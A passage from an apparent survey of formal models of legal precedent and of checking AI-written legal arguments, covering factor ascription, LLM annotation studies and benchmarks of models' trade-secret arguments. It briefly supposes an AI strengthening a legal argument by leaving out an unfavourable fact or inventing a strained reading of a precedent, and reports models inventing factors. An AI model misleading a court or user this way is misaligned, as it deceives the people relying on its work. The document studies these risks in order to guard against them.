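| Case A: plaintiff wins | Required | Required | Required |
| Case B: plaintiff wins | Required | Required | Permitted |
| Case C: plaintiff wins | Required | Permitted | Permitted |
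| No agreement: plaintiff wins | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Ruling for the defendant in Case C | Overrules in part | Distinguishes | Distinguishes |

The plaintiff's lawyer made the same argument three times. All three instances were sound under the strict rule, two under the reason model and one under the result model. A checker that reports "two of three arguments are sound" therefore applies the reason model, perhaps without its users noticing that legal philosophers dispute which model is correct.

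For most common law courts, the strict rule is the hardest of the three to defend, because a checker using it would report an error whenever a court distinguished a precedent in the ordinary way. The other two rules are more evenly matched.

### When a court narrows an earlier court's reason

Under the reason model, the plaintiff must win Case B because the earlier court relied on the agreement alone. This result assumes that everyone can tell what the earlier court relied on and that later courts have to accept it.

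American courts don't agree on the first point. *The Adjudicative Model of Precedent* (2023) finds that the US Supreme Court alone has recently used four different tests for what counts as a holding, and each would treat the running precedent differently:

- If the holding is only that this outcome follows from these facts, the security measures (F6) are part of it and Case B is open.
- If it is the main rationale for the outcome, only the agreement (F4) counts and the plaintiff must win Case B.
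- If it includes anything without which the outcome would have been different, the answer depends on whether the plaintiff would have lost with its plans lying about.
- If it includes every proposition on the court's route to its conclusion, later courts must also accept intermediate steps, such as a finding that the agreement created a confidential relationship.

The Ninth Circuit and the state courts of Arizona, Illinois, Maryland and Minnesota use another approach. A checker must adopt one test for each court before it can fill in the "reason".

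Even when a precedent's reason is clear, a later court may rewrite it. Mullins (2026), in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, calls this restrictive reinterpretation. In his example, a court has ruled that an airline discriminated against a passenger by refusing to carry her dog. The court's reason was that the dog was an assistance animal. The dog was also on a leash, but the court did not rely on that. A later passenger's assistance dog is not on a leash. To avoid ruling for this passenger, the later court says the first decision also depended on the leash.

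Courts sometimes avoid a precedent by reading it narrowly. The English doctrine of "common employment" prevented employees from holding their employer liable for injuries caused by a fellow employee. Before the doctrine was abolished, the House of Lords avoided it by reading the old cases as covering only employees engaged in the same activity.

Formally, the later court replaces the reason *R* with a larger one, *R*′, made up of factors that were present in the precedent and favoured its winner:

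*R* ⊆ *R*′ ⊆ *P*<sub>w</sub>.

A court could thus replace {F4} with {F4, F6} in the running precedent, and it would then be free to decide Case B either way. This change would not free it to do the same in Case A, because {F4, F6} is the largest reason available and Case A contains both factors.

Mullins proves that if courts may expand every *R* to *P*<sub>w</sub>, the reason model becomes equivalent to the result model. The earlier court's explanation then has no effect on what later courts must do.

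Lamond, the philosopher behind the reason model, regards this move as a second way of distinguishing, so even he might let a court treat Case B as open. He thinks that for most purposes it doesn't matter whether one calls the move distinguishing or reinterpretation. Horty disagrees, and considers it an implied overruling. Mullins largely sides with Horty, because a court that distinguishes the precedent in Case C keeps the old ranking and adds a new one, while a court that reinterprets it in Case B deletes the ranking of F4 above F1, leaving only the weaker ranking of F4 and F6 together above F1. But Mullins calls this *constrained* overruling, since the earlier outcome still stands and binds any case at least as strong.

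Mullins suggests two limits that would keep the models distinct in practice. First, the power to reinterpret a precedent may belong mainly to courts that could overrule it anyway. Second, later decisions can entrench a reason. Suppose another plaintiff with an agreement and a unique product (F15), but no security measures, has since won despite F1, and that court also relied on the agreement alone. A court could now say that the agreement in the first case was enough only with security measures, but it can't say this of the second case, because that plaintiff had none. Mullins thinks the court could still reinterpret only the first case, but that doing so would look opportunistic.

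Treating the absence of a leash as a factor for the airline doesn't solve the problem in general. Mullins points out that when a fact helps one side, its absence often favours neither, and that a judgment sometimes omits a fact that was present.

Checking an argument about Case B therefore requires first knowing which court will hear it and whether that court can overrule the precedent. The check should also cover how the argument describes any change to the precedent. Writing in a brief that the earlier court *required* security measures misdescribes the precedent, but asking an appeal court to *limit* the precedent to plaintiffs who took those measures does not.

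### Whole cases or separate issues

All three accounts in the table compare whole cases. Bench-Capon and Atkinson think they should compare individual issues instead, because judges usually cite a precedent for one issue and ignore the rest of it. They used a series of six cases to show that comparing issues separately forces more outcomes. Doing so also changes the verdicts in the running example.

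They assign each factor to one or more issues. Three of the issues matter here:

| Issue | Precedent | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was the information valuable? | No factors | No factors | No factors | F16 for the defendant |
| Did the plaintiff keep it secret? | F4, F6 | F4, F6 | F4 | F4, F6 |
| Was there a confidential relationship? | F4 against F1 | F4, F21 against F1 | F4, F21 against F1 | F4 against F1 |

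Bench-Capon and Atkinson treat the information as a trade secret unless the defendant disputes it, and they presume that the defendant used it. In Case B, the defendant has no factor on value or secrecy, so only the confidential relationship is in dispute. The missing security measures belong to a different issue. On the disputed issue, the new plaintiff has every factor the earlier one had, plus the defendant's knowledge (F21). The plaintiff must now win even under the result model, so the result and reason models no longer differ on Case B.

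Case C becomes less stable. The precedent settles the issue of the confidential relationship, so the outcome depends on whether the information was valuable. On that issue, reverse engineering favors the defendant and nothing favors the plaintiff, so the plaintiff's position looks weaker than it did when the models compared whole cases.

But this depends on which issues the security measures (F6) fall under. Bench-Capon and Atkinson note that the court in *Mason*, one of their six cases, seems to have weighed security measures directly against reverse engineering, and they suggest that F6 may also belong under value. If a checker makes that change and a decision like *Mason* binds the court, security measures outweigh reverse engineering on the first issue and the agreement outweighs the disclosure on the third. The plaintiff, whose position was weak before the change, then *must* win Case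 C.

A checker therefore has to make legal judgments beforehand about which issues to list, which factors belong under each, and what to presume about undisputed issues. Ideally these judgments come from a statute or a leading case. In American trade secret law, they came from the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of the law by legal scholars.

Some precedents only supply such a list. Bench-Capon and Atkinson take this point from the philosopher Adam Rigoni, whose example is *Lemon v. Kurtzman* (1971). The US Supreme Court set out a three-part test in that case, since abandoned, for whether a law unconstitutionally supports religion. Later courts cited *Lemon* for the test, which a ranking of the factors in the case would not have captured.

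Rigoni also points to decisions with several independent grounds. In one dispute over a yacht basin, a trial judge gave three reasons for awarding the defendant its legal fees and considered each sufficient. Such decisions are easier to handle, since a checker can record each ground as its own reason. It should not merge them, because the precedent would then appear to bind only cases in which all three are present.

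### Reasoning in several steps

Judges often reason from the basic facts to an outcome through intermediate conclusions like those in CATO's hierarchy. *Hierarchical Precedential Constraint* (van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, 2023) extends the result model so that precedents can force each of these steps.

Their definition applies the same test repeatedly. A case base forces a conclusion in a new case if the court has already reached that conclusion there. It also forces the conclusion if some precedent reached it, everything that supported it in the precedent is present or forced in the new case, and everything present or forced against it in the new case was also in the precedent.

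In one example, a court has found a confidential relationship and efforts to maintain secrecy, but has not decided whether the information was a trade secret. One precedent holds that a plaintiff with a trade secret and a confidential relationship wins. That precedent alone does not decide the case, because the court has not yet found a trade secret. In a second precedent, the court found a trade secret based on efforts to maintain secrecy, even though the information was known or available elsewhere. Under the second precedent, the current court must find a trade secret, and under the first, it must then rule for the plaintiff.

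The second precedent supports this argument even if the defendant won that case, for example because there was no confidential relationship. HYPO could not have generated the argument because it cited a precedent only for the side that had won it. A checker that enforces HYPO's condition would reject a good citation, so it should check which side won the *issue* for which the brief cites the case.

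Several-step reasoning also makes an incomplete case base more dangerous. In the ordinary result model, adding a precedent never cancels an outcome that another precedent forces, although it may force the opposite outcome as well. With several-step reasoning, a new precedent can cancel a forced outcome. In the example, if the information in the second precedent had not been available elsewhere, and a third precedent forced the conclusion that the new plaintiff's information was, the second precedent would no longer force the finding of a trade secret. A checker that missed the third precedent would wrongly report that finding as forced.

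Experts disagree about whether to allow this kind of reasoning. The hierarchical model lets a court disregard a difference in basic facts once the two cases share a more abstract conclusion. Bench-Capon thinks abstract concerns should explain decisions but not determine which outcomes a precedent forces. The designer of a checker has to pick one of these positions. If the checker uses intermediate steps, it should print the whole chain so that a lawyer can see which precedent supports each step.

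### Facts that come in degrees

A judge often has to decide how much is enough for a factor to apply. Bench-Capon and Atkinson discuss a tax example about whether someone who moved abroad has changed their fiscal domicile, the country with the main right to tax them. Suppose a court found that an absence of 18 months was long enough to count in favour of a change, and the next taxpayer has been away for 15 months.

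Suppose an earlier court held that an absence of 18 months was long, and a new court must decide whether 15 months is too. If only the earlier result binds, it covers absences of 18 months or more, and the new court is free to decide either way. If the earlier judge also said that any absence over a year is long, and this reason binds, the new court must treat 15 months as long. The choice between the result model and the reason model therefore arises again, before the court compares any factors.

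Researchers disagree about how the models should represent matters of degree. Horty uses "factors with magnitude", which compare a value, such as the length of an absence, with a threshold. In his first attempt, which replaced simple factors with dimensions, the reason model bound courts in exactly the same cases as the result model, so he later revised it. Rigoni treats precedents as fixing "switching points", the values at which a feature starts or stops favouring a side. Prakken compared the two approaches formally, representing cases directly by their positions on dimensions.

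Bench-Capon and Atkinson object that this last step combines two questions. They would first use precedents about thresholds to decide which factors apply, then use precedents about priorities to compare those factors. A checker could then report the two kinds of error separately. To support a claim that disclosure to 40 outsiders destroys secrecy, for example, a brief would need a precedent about the number of outsiders, not one that only ranks F10 against another factor.

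The division works less well when two measurements depend on each other. A court might accept a shorter absence from someone who earned nearly all of their income abroad, so a fixed threshold for each would give the wrong answer. For these cases, Bench-Capon and Atkinson suggest a combined factor such as "enough income, given the absence".

A dimension may also have a middle range that favours neither side. In *Emery v. Marcan*, the court said that showing drawings to a few outsiders for a particular purpose did not necessarily destroy their secrecy. Such a disclosure helps neither the defendant nor the plaintiff. A checker therefore needs up to two thresholds for each dimension, along with the decisions that set them. If no decision has set a threshold, the checker should report it as unsettled instead of choosing a convenient number.

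### Conflicting precedents

Horty proposed that when a case base already contains contradictions, a court only has to avoid adding new ones. Canavotto (2022) developed this proposal in *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases* and proved that under it a court always has at least one permitted ruling and is never required to rule for both sides.

The proof also yields a practical test of a proposed ruling and the reason for it. An earlier case is a *defeater* if the other side won it for a reason that is also present in the new case, and the factors in the proposed reason were among those that lost. An earlier case is a *supporter* if the same side won it for a reason that the proposed one includes, even though all the opposing factors in the new case were present in the earlier one too. The precedents bar the ruling exactly when it has a defeater and no supporter.

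Adding a conflicting decision to the running example shows how this works. In this second precedent, the plaintiff had only an agreement (F4), and the defendant won because of the disclosure in negotiations (F1). The two precedents rank F1 and F4 in opposite orders.

In Case B, the defendant again argues that it should win because of F1. The original precedent is a defeater for that ruling. The second precedent would be a supporter if its plaintiff had every factor that the plaintiff in Case B has, but it included no finding that the defendant knew the information was confidential (F21). A ruling for the defendant therefore has no supporter, and the plaintiff must still win.

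Without F21, the second precedent would be a supporter and the court could rule either way. In the reason model, F21 made no difference to Case B before the conflict arose, but now the outcome depends on it. A brief that treats such a detail as irrelevant may be wrong once someone finds a contrary decision.

The test is also quick. Applying the definition directly would require checking all the millions of possible pairs of reasons. Canavotto's version takes at most two comparisons for each earlier case, or fewer than 300 for CATO's whole collection.

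When precedents conflict and both outcomes are permitted, Canavotto suggests preferring the ruling with fewer defeaters, provided it has at least as many supporters. This is a sensible tie-breaker between precedents of equal authority. But it gives a minor court's decision the same weight as one from the highest court, whereas lawyers would give the highest court's decision more weight.

### Which court decided, and when

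Di Florio and colleagues resolve conflicts by court and date, but they must also handle decisions that should never have had authority. English lawyers call a decision *per incuriam* ("through lack of care") if the court overlooked a precedent or rule that bound it. In the formal version, a decision is *per incuriam* if the court went against a binding precedent without the power to do so.

These errors can form chains. Suppose a court overrules a precedent but ignores another decision that bound it. The overruling then fails, and the precedent binds again. But if a court had already overruled that other decision, the overruling succeeds. A checker has to follow the chain to its end, and a single missing case can reverse the answer.

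Whether a court may disregard a per incuriam decision depends partly on the rank of the court that made it. The English Court of Appeal held in *Young v Bristol Aeroplane* that it may disregard its own per incuriam decisions. But in *Cassell v Broome*, the House of Lords insisted that the Court of Appeal had to follow a House of Lords decision even if it thought that decision was per incuriam.

The logic leaves open when a precedent is relevant to a new case. Di Florio and colleagues deliberately allow any theory of relevance, and the choice of theory has large effects. Suppose the precedent in the running example comes from the Court of Appeal, and the High Court, one level below, decides Case C for the defendant because of reverse engineering. The High Court then hears Case D, in which the only factors are an agreement and reverse engineering.

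On the reason model, the judge in Case C properly distinguished the precedent, so the defendant must win Case D. On the strict rule, however, the judge disobeyed the Court of Appeal, so the decision in Case C has no authority, the old rule still applies, and the plaintiff must win Case D.

A checker therefore has to record each precedent's court, date and any later treatment, as well as which courts must follow their own earlier decisions. It also has to specify the date of the audit, because a court may overrule a precedent after a lawyer has cited it.

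### Reporting more than one verdict

A checker could avoid choosing a theory by reporting the verdict under each one. This works quite well for the three accounts in the table, because they are nested when they compare whole cases in a consistent case base. The reason model requires everything the result model requires, and the strict rule requires everything the reason model does. The checker can then report which assumptions are needed to claim that a court "must" decide a certain way. The claim needs almost no assumptions in Case A. In Case B it depends on the assumption that the earlier court's reason binds, and in Case C on the assumption that courts may not distinguish.

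The other choices do not follow such a neat pattern. Three accounts, each comparing cases as a whole or by issue, with or without the power to reinterpret, give twelve combinations. Setting thresholds and moving factors between issues add more. An AI's argument will often pass under at least one combination, so "valid on some accounts" is a very weak endorsement. Requiring arguments to pass under every combination would rule out the plaintiff's argument in Case B, which many judges would accept.

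Whether a precedent binds a court, and whether the court can overrule it, are facts about the legal system rather than matters of theory, so a checker can look them up. It should fix those settings first and vary only the others. It can then report the assumption the verdict depends on, which is more useful to a lawyer than a column of labels. For Case B before an appeal court, the report might read: "The plaintiff must win, unless this court limits the precedent to plaintiffs who took security measures."

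A checker can reject some arguments without taking a side in these disputes. Neither the strict rule nor Horty's models help the defence lawyer whose client never signed an agreement, because a rule about defendants who signed doesn't apply to those who didn't. Comparing issues separately or narrowing the earlier court's reason doesn't help her either.

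## Reading factors out of judgments

The verdicts on Cases A, B and C each started from a table of factors, which we could simply list because the example is invented. Real courts and AI systems write prose, so someone has to work out which factors a judgment contains before a checker can apply any of the models. Researchers call this task factor ascription. If it is done wrongly, the formal test still returns a definite verdict, but for a case with different factors from the one the court decided.

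### From prose to factors

Finding factors in judgments starts with a list of factors to look for. American trade secret law has had one for decades, and *Computer-Assisted Creation of Boolean Search Rules for Text Classification* (2021) describes a collection of 172 trade-secret cases that legal experts labelled with its 26 factors. In many areas of law, someone has to write the list first. *Toward Automatically Identifying Legally Relevant Factors* (Gray, Šavelka and colleagues, 2022) presents one for American drug-stop cases, in which courts decide whether police who stopped a car had enough suspicion of drug trafficking to hold it until a drug-sniffing dog arrived. Legal experts drew up 19 factors from their litigation experience and reading hundreds of opinions. The factors include nervous behaviour, unusual travel plans and a "masking agent", such as a strong air freshener.

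Another factor on the list is the driver's refusal to let police search the car. US law forbids treating a refusal as a sign that drugs are present, yet refusals appear often in opinions that found suspicion. A checker that loaded the whole list into the reason model would count a refusal towards suspicion. A list that works well for labelling cases may therefore need legal review before anyone uses it to test arguments.

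Once the reader has a list of factors, they have to find the passages that establish them. About 90% of the sentences in the drug-stop opinions describe no factor, and some that mention one don't establish it. In one example from Gray and colleagues, a deputy testifies that a driver appeared "excessively nervous" throughout the encounter. In another, the court remarks that law-abiding people also get nervous around police, so nervousness has limited significance. The wording is similar, but only the deputy's testimony is about this driver. Judgments also recount the facts of other cases and repeat what each party alleged. If the judgment in the running precedent had mentioned the defendant's argument that anyone could reverse-engineer the process, that alone would not establish F16.

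The reader then decides whether each factor is present, which is hard when the judgment is silent. The court in the running precedent made no finding about what the defendant knew. The defendant may not have known that the information was confidential, or nobody may have raised the point. CATO leaves out F21 either way. According to *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021), security measures are the only subject for which CATO has a pair of opposed factors, F6 and F19. Prakken formally examines the difference between an absent factor and a negated one, and a checker should record that difference. A lawyer can accurately write in a brief that the earlier court "made no finding" about the defendant's knowledge, but writing that the court "found that the defendant did not know" would misdescribe the precedent.

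Some of these decisions are questions of law. Bench-Capon and Atkinson call cases that constrain which facts amount to which factors "ascription precedents". Suppose a court has held, in a binding precedent, that a locked desk drawer is not a security measure. A reader who then assigns F6 to a plaintiff because of a locked drawer makes a legal error, even if she read the judgment carefully.

The reason model also needs the court's stated reason, which may be the hardest part to extract. *AnnoCaseLaw* (2025), a benchmark of American negligence opinions from three states, tested whether models could reproduce the annotations of three final-year law students. Frontier models did better on the facts and the outcome than on the passages that apply the law to the facts, where a court usually explains why one side won. The verdict on Case B depends on such a passage. But nobody independently annotated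 the opinions a second time, so some of the models' apparent errors may be points on which lawyers would disagree.

### How well people and models label factors

Trained people don't agree very well either. For the drug-stop project, six law students and a recent graduate had 10 to 15 hours of training, a glossary of the factors and detailed guidelines, and at least two of them read each of 211 cases. Their agreement averaged 0.57 on Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two readers agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Agreement rose from 0.54 in the first hundred cases to 0.60 in the second, so practice seems to have helped. A legal professional then settled the disputed labels.

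Gray and colleagues trained an older language model, RoBERTa, on the results. It identified the common factors fairly well but missed several rare ones completely. This is a serious weakness in a checker, because a single rare factor can decide whether a precedent binds. The model also found some sentences that the students overlooked, including a driver's statement, "I don't have to let you search."

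The same group tested GPT-4 in 2023. Gray, Savelka and colleagues, in *Can GPT Alleviate the Burden of Annotation?*, gave it almost the same guidelines as the human annotators, and its labels matched an expert's on 80% of sentences. This sounds better than it is. A program that answered "no factor" every time would have matched on roughly 90%. Kappa was 0.41, while Gwet's AC1, a statistic that copes better with lopsided data, was 0.77. (Lopsided data can also accompany very high scores. Two experts who rated AI-written legal propositions for *LP-Eval* (2026) reached an AC1 of 0.96, but most of their ratings were favourable.)

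The most useful figure for testing arguments is the overlap between the factors that GPT-4 and the expert found in each case. Gray and colleagues divided the number of factors both found by the number at least one found, and the average was 0.63. If the two had found eight different factors between them, they would have agreed on about five. The formal models take the complete set of factors as input, so disagreement on this scale would often change the verdict.

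GPT-4 was more useful as an assistant. Law students who started from its suggestions agreed with the expert as closely as students who started without them, and they worked faster.

Current models are much stronger than the GPT-4 of 2023, and annotation projects now rely heavily on them. For *Gavel* (2026), a test of legal summaries, four undergraduates extracted 26 checklist items per case by correcting GPT-5's first draft. On the ten longest summaries, the agreement score between annotators was 83.6 out of 100. These items aren't factors, and annotators who start from the same draft may agree partly because they leave the same mistakes uncorrected.

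### Discovering new factors

Writing a list of factors can take experts and hundreds of opinions, so a language model might write it instead. Gray, Savelka and colleagues tried this on 174 of the drug-stop cases in *Using LLMs to Discover Legal Factors* (2024), without showing the models the experts' list.

GPT-4 first located the part of each opinion that contained the court's analysis and conclusion. On 103 opinions that an attorney had also marked up, GPT-4's passages contained an average of 97% of the factors found in the attorney's passages. GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.1 then read 50 of these extracts in batches of ten and proposed factors. The proposals overlapped and varied in breadth, so they had to be merged and redefined. In one version, a person who didn't know this area of law did this after reading three cases and a set of instructions. In another, a language model followed the same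 instructions.

Gray and colleagues compared the lists by labelling the cases using each one and training two standard statistical methods to predict whether the court had found suspicion. The scores below are correlations between predicted and actual outcomes, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing.

| Factor list | Labelled by | Random forest | Elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' list | Expert | 0.66 | 0.56 |
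| Experts' list | Llama 3 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Experts' list | GPT-4o | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Discovered, refined by a person | Llama 3 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Discovered, refined by a person | GPT-4o | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Discovered, refined by a model | Llama 3 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| Discovered, refined by a model | GPT-4o | 0.20 | 0.36 |

With random forest, the discovered factors, even after a person had refined them, predicted outcomes less well than the experts' factors. With elastic net, the best human-refined result equalled the expert one, but the test set had only about 35 cases, so a few lucky predictions could explain the tie. The fully automatic lists did worst overall, although with GPT-4o's labels and elastic net, the automatic list slightly beat the other two. Results also depended heavily on which model applied the labels. With the experts' list, switching from Llama 3 to GPT-4o lowered both scores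 by 0.20.

Predicting outcomes is an imperfect test of a factor list. All of the discovered lists included the officer's training and experience, which opinions often mention. But training bears on whether a judge believes the officer's testimony, and it can't make a driver more suspicious. Other proposed factors were too broad or too narrow. Llama's proposals included both "Unusual Behavior", which covers nearly anything, and unusual behaviour in a high-crime neighbourhood. Breadth affects the formal models because broad factors make cases look alike and narrow ones make them easier to distinguish.

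Llama also proposed the use of disguise or deception as a factor, which the experts had missed. The researchers traced this to a Pennsylvania case, *Commonwealth v. Valdivia*, in which a trooper testified that smugglers wrap drugs in Christmas paper around the holidays to blend in with innocent motorists. Gray and colleagues think this could be a new factor, or a variety of the existing factor for suspicious luggage, if other courts have relied on it too. Suggestions like this may be the best use of discovery for a checker, because a model that reads new opinions can propose factors missing from a fixed list for a lawyer to accept or reject.

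### Factors inside language models

A model may label a passage as F16 because the passage describes a process that someone could learn by taking the product apart, or just because it contains the words "reverse engineering". The label is the same either way, so Zhang and Ashley looked for the factors in the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it reads.

Zhang and Ashley used three small open models, two from the Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma family, with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. Other AI systems wrote and labelled nearly 8,000 passages of two to four sentences, most built around one factor. A human check of 220 passages confirmed the labels on 217. For each factor, Zhang and Ashley then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell from the models' activations whether the factor was present.

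All 26 factors could be read from all three models, with scores from 0.998 to 1.000. The score is the chance that a random passage with the factor ranks above a random passage without it. But a program that only counted words and pairs of adjacent words also scored almost perfectly, so the experiment can't show whether the models represent the legal concept or just the usual vocabulary for it. The training and test passages came from the same process, which probably made the wording easy to learn. Two of the four sample passages for F19 (no security measures) contain the same sentence about specifications on a shared drive with no access controls.

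Zhang and Ashley also used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations down into thousands of features. A single well-chosen feature scored about 0.95 on average, compared with 0.53 to 0.58 for five features picked at random. In the smallest model, the best feature for F16 was also the best one for F25, which applies when the defendant *actually* reverse-engineered the product, so that feature may track reverse engineering as a topic. A checker should distinguish the two factors because the law treats them differently. However, the full activations did separate each factor from the rest, so the shared feature doesn't prove that the model confuses them.

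A better test would change the legal facts and keep the words. Zhang and Ashley suggest passages in which someone other than the plaintiff takes the security measures. For instance, if the *defendant* locked the plans away, a word counter would find "locked" and "plans" and might wrongly report F6. They also propose suppressing or amplifying a feature to see whether the model's output changes. Without that evidence, a probe could detect a factor that has no effect on the arguments the model writes. The probes still need testing on full judgments, where several factors occur together and the parties dispute the facts.

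### Reasoning without labelled precedents

Another approach leaves the precedents as prose. *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* (Fungwacharakorn, Zin and colleagues, 2025) starts with only the new case's factors. A language model reads each earlier case and determines whether those factors cover everything relevant in it. If they do, the model picks out the factors that apply, and a formal method combines the precedents to predict an outcome.

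The formal method differs from Horty's models. It starts with a default outcome, which a precedent for the other side can displace. A more detailed precedent with the opposite outcome can then displace that one. A precedent counts only if the new case has *all* of its factors, and the method ignores which side each factor favours.

In the running example, if the default is a win for the defendant, this method predicts that the plaintiff wins Case A. It also predicts that the plaintiff wins Case C, because the precedent's factors are all present and reverse engineering is merely an extra fact. In Case B the security measures are missing, so the precedent doesn't count and the defendant wins by default. If the default is a win for the plaintiff, the plaintiff wins all three. This method always predicts a winner, even where the precedent leaves the court free to decide either way, so neither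 set of answers matches either of Horty's models.

Fungwacharakorn and colleagues tested the approach on invented credit card applications with ten possible factors, such as a limited credit history or a stable job. Each test set had ten earlier applications and five new ones. An answer counted as correct if it matched what the formal method would predict from perfectly labelled cases, so the experiment measured how accurately the models identified factors, not whether the decisions were right.

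When the new case had six factors, GPT-4o with this method was correct 24% or 46% of the time, depending on the default. Giving GPT-4o all the cases in one prompt worked better, at 54% and 60%. When the new case had all ten factors, the method was correct 98% and 96% of the time, compared with 18% and 80% for the single prompt.

The improvement is less impressive than it looks, because a new case with all ten factors covers every possible earlier case, so the model only has to answer "yes" each time. With six factors, the chance that a randomly chosen combination is covered is 2<sup>6−10</sup>, or about 6%, and the models said "yes" far too often. Even when an earlier case was covered, they extracted its factors correctly only about 80% of the time, which is surprisingly low because the researchers had kept only descriptions from which a model had already extracted the right factors using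 the same prompt.

The approach still needs factor lists, since someone has to supply the factors of the new case. But nobody has to label a whole case base in advance, and the owner of confidential cases can keep their text private.

### How small errors add up

A complete profile of one case requires 26 decisions, one for each of CATO's factors. Comparing a new case with a single precedent requires two profiles, or 52 decisions. If each decision is 99% accurate and errors are independent, the chance that both profiles are entirely right is

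0.99<sup>52</sup> ≈ 0.59.

About two comparisons in five would contain at least one wrong factor. At 95% accuracy, only 7% of comparisons would be free of errors. Getting both profiles right 95% of the time would require about 99.9% accuracy per decision.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A reader who mistakes F16 for F25 gets two decisions wrong at once. When errors cluster in some profiles, more of the others have none. With an average accuracy of 99%, the share of comparisons without errors could be anywhere from 48% to 99%, depending on how the errors are distributed.

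Overall accuracy can also mislead, because most factors are absent from most cases. Suppose a case has 5 of the 26 factors. A program that never invents a factor but misses one in twenty of those present would be about 99% accurate, yet it would miss at least one factor in nearly a quarter of such cases.

Many errors don't affect the verdict. Under the reason model, the plaintiff in Case A must win as long as the checker has identified the earlier court's reason and made 14 other decisions correctly. It must find the agreement (F4) in the new case, find the disclosure (F1) in the precedent, and avoid giving the new case any of the other 12 defendant factors. At 99% accuracy, all 14 will be right 87% of the time. The result model depends on 25 decisions, so the figure falls to 78%. It is more fragile because the new plaintiff must also match any plaintiff factor that the checker wrongly adds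 to the precedent.

Case C shows that missing one factor in the new case can make the checker approve a false claim. If the checker misses reverse engineering (F16), Case C looks identical to the precedent, and the plaintiff must win under both models. An AI arguing for the plaintiff can strengthen its argument by leaving that fact out, so the checker should take the new case's factors from the court record and not from the AI's argument.

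### When reasonable readers disagree

The arithmetic assumes that every decision has one right answer. Some of the disagreement among the law students was probably carelessness, but some judgments allow more than one reading.

Rigoni (2024), in *Toward representing interpretation in factor-based models of precedent*, proposes keeping all reasonable readings of a precedent, which then binds a later court only if every reading compels the same result. In one of Rigoni's examples, a court finds that a taxpayer changed residence after spending 18 months abroad and earning 60% of her income there. The court could have thought that both facts favoured a change, that the time abroad favoured it and outweighed an income share that was too low, or that the income share favoured it and outweighed a stay that was too short. A later taxpayer with 19 months abroad and 65% of her income earned there has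 a stronger case on all three readings, so the court must find a change. If the later taxpayer has spent 18 months abroad and nothing is known about her income, the readings conflict and the court is free to decide either way.

The same idea works when the earlier court's reason is unclear. Suppose the judgment in the running example's precedent discusses both the agreement and the locked plans, but lawyers reasonably disagree about whether the court relied on both.

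The plaintiff must win Case A on either reading, and Case C is open on both, so neither case requires settling the disagreement. The readings give different results only in Case B, so under this proposal the precedent doesn't bind there. A brief that uses "must" for Case B relies on one reading and should acknowledge that.

Rigoni warns that keeping several readings of every case could make a model very large, but a checker can often avoid listing them. If the doubts are independent, it can resolve each one against the side that claims the court *must* rule for it, and run the test once. When the plaintiff makes that claim, the checker leaves doubtful plaintiff factors out of the new case and includes doubtful defendant factors. In the precedent, it drops doubtful defendant factors and assumes that the court relied on every plaintiff factor it could plausibly have relied on. If the outcome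 is still forced, it is forced on every reading. This shortcut can be too strict when doubts are linked, as in the tax example, where the two facts can't both have counted against the outcome. The checker then has to test the readings one at a time.

Someone still has to decide which readings are reasonable, and each additional reading can only make precedents bind less. An AI could escape a precedent by inventing a strained interpretation and citing its conflict with the other readings. Disagreement among trained annotators would be better evidence of real doubt. Models might help find such disagreement. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) reports that models were less certain about questions on which three human readers of court opinions and dissents disagreed. Those questions concerned judges' legal philosophy, so whether models are also less certain about disputed factors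 needs a separate test.

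## Language models tested on factor-based argument

A language model that argues badly from a judgment may have misread the facts, or read them correctly and then reasoned badly. To test the reasoning separately, researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and their colleagues gave models each case as a ready-made list of factors. A program with the same lists can check what the model writes about the cases and, for some tasks, calculate the correct answer.

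### Three-step arguments from lists of factors

Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention*, gave eight models a current trade-secret dispute and two precedents, and asked for a three-step argument. A program generated the cases by combining CATO's factors, usually 11 to 13 per case. GPT-4.1 then listed the factors each argument attributed to each case, and a program compared this list with the factors actually in the case.

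Each of the three tests used 30 sets of cases. In the standard test, the plaintiff had won the first precedent and the defendant the second. The second test reversed this order, so the model had to use the outcomes to choose which precedent to cite for each side. In the third, the current case shared no factors with either precedent, and the prompt instructed the model to report this and stop.

Let *t* be the total number of factors in the three cases, *h* the number the model attributed to a case that lacked them, and *u* the number it attributed correctly. The score for avoiding invented factors is 1 − *h*/*t*, and the score for factors used is *u*/*t*. The abstention rate is the share of the 30 impossible sets on which the model stopped.

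| | Avoiding invented factors (standard test) | Factors used (standard test) | Abstained (impossible test) | Avoiding invented factors (impossible test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.6% | 85.2% | 86.67% | 99.2% |
| Qwen-QWQ-32B | 91.7% | 61.4% | 56.67% | 90.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 97.0% | 54.0% | 50.00% | 94.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 91.4% | 72.6% | 23.33% | 88.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 96.4% | 77.5% | 3.33% | 91.6% |
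| Llama 4 Scout | 96.5% | 69.5% | 0% | 86.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.0% | 42.5% | 0% | 88.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 92.4% | 64.6% | 0% | 84.9% |

The score for avoiding invented factors makes models that mention few factors look better than they are, because it divides the number of invented factors by the number in the cases instead of the number the model mentioned. GPT-4o-mini scored slightly higher than Llama 3 70B but mentioned far fewer factors. About 7% of the factors GPT-4o-mini attributed to a case were wrong, compared with 4.5% for Llama 3 70B and 0.4% for GPT-4o.

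The score for factors used falls by the same amount whichever factor is omitted. In one argument, Llama 3 8B failed to mention that in both the current case and the precedent cited by the plaintiff, the defendant had received development information from a former employee of the plaintiff (F7). This only weakened the plaintiff's argument. Leaving out a distinction that hurts one's own side is worse, because it can mislead the court. Some omissions may also be due to lack of space, though Zhang and colleagues considered their length limit sufficient. They allowed most models 500 tokens, or fewer than 400 words, for cases with about 36 factors between them.

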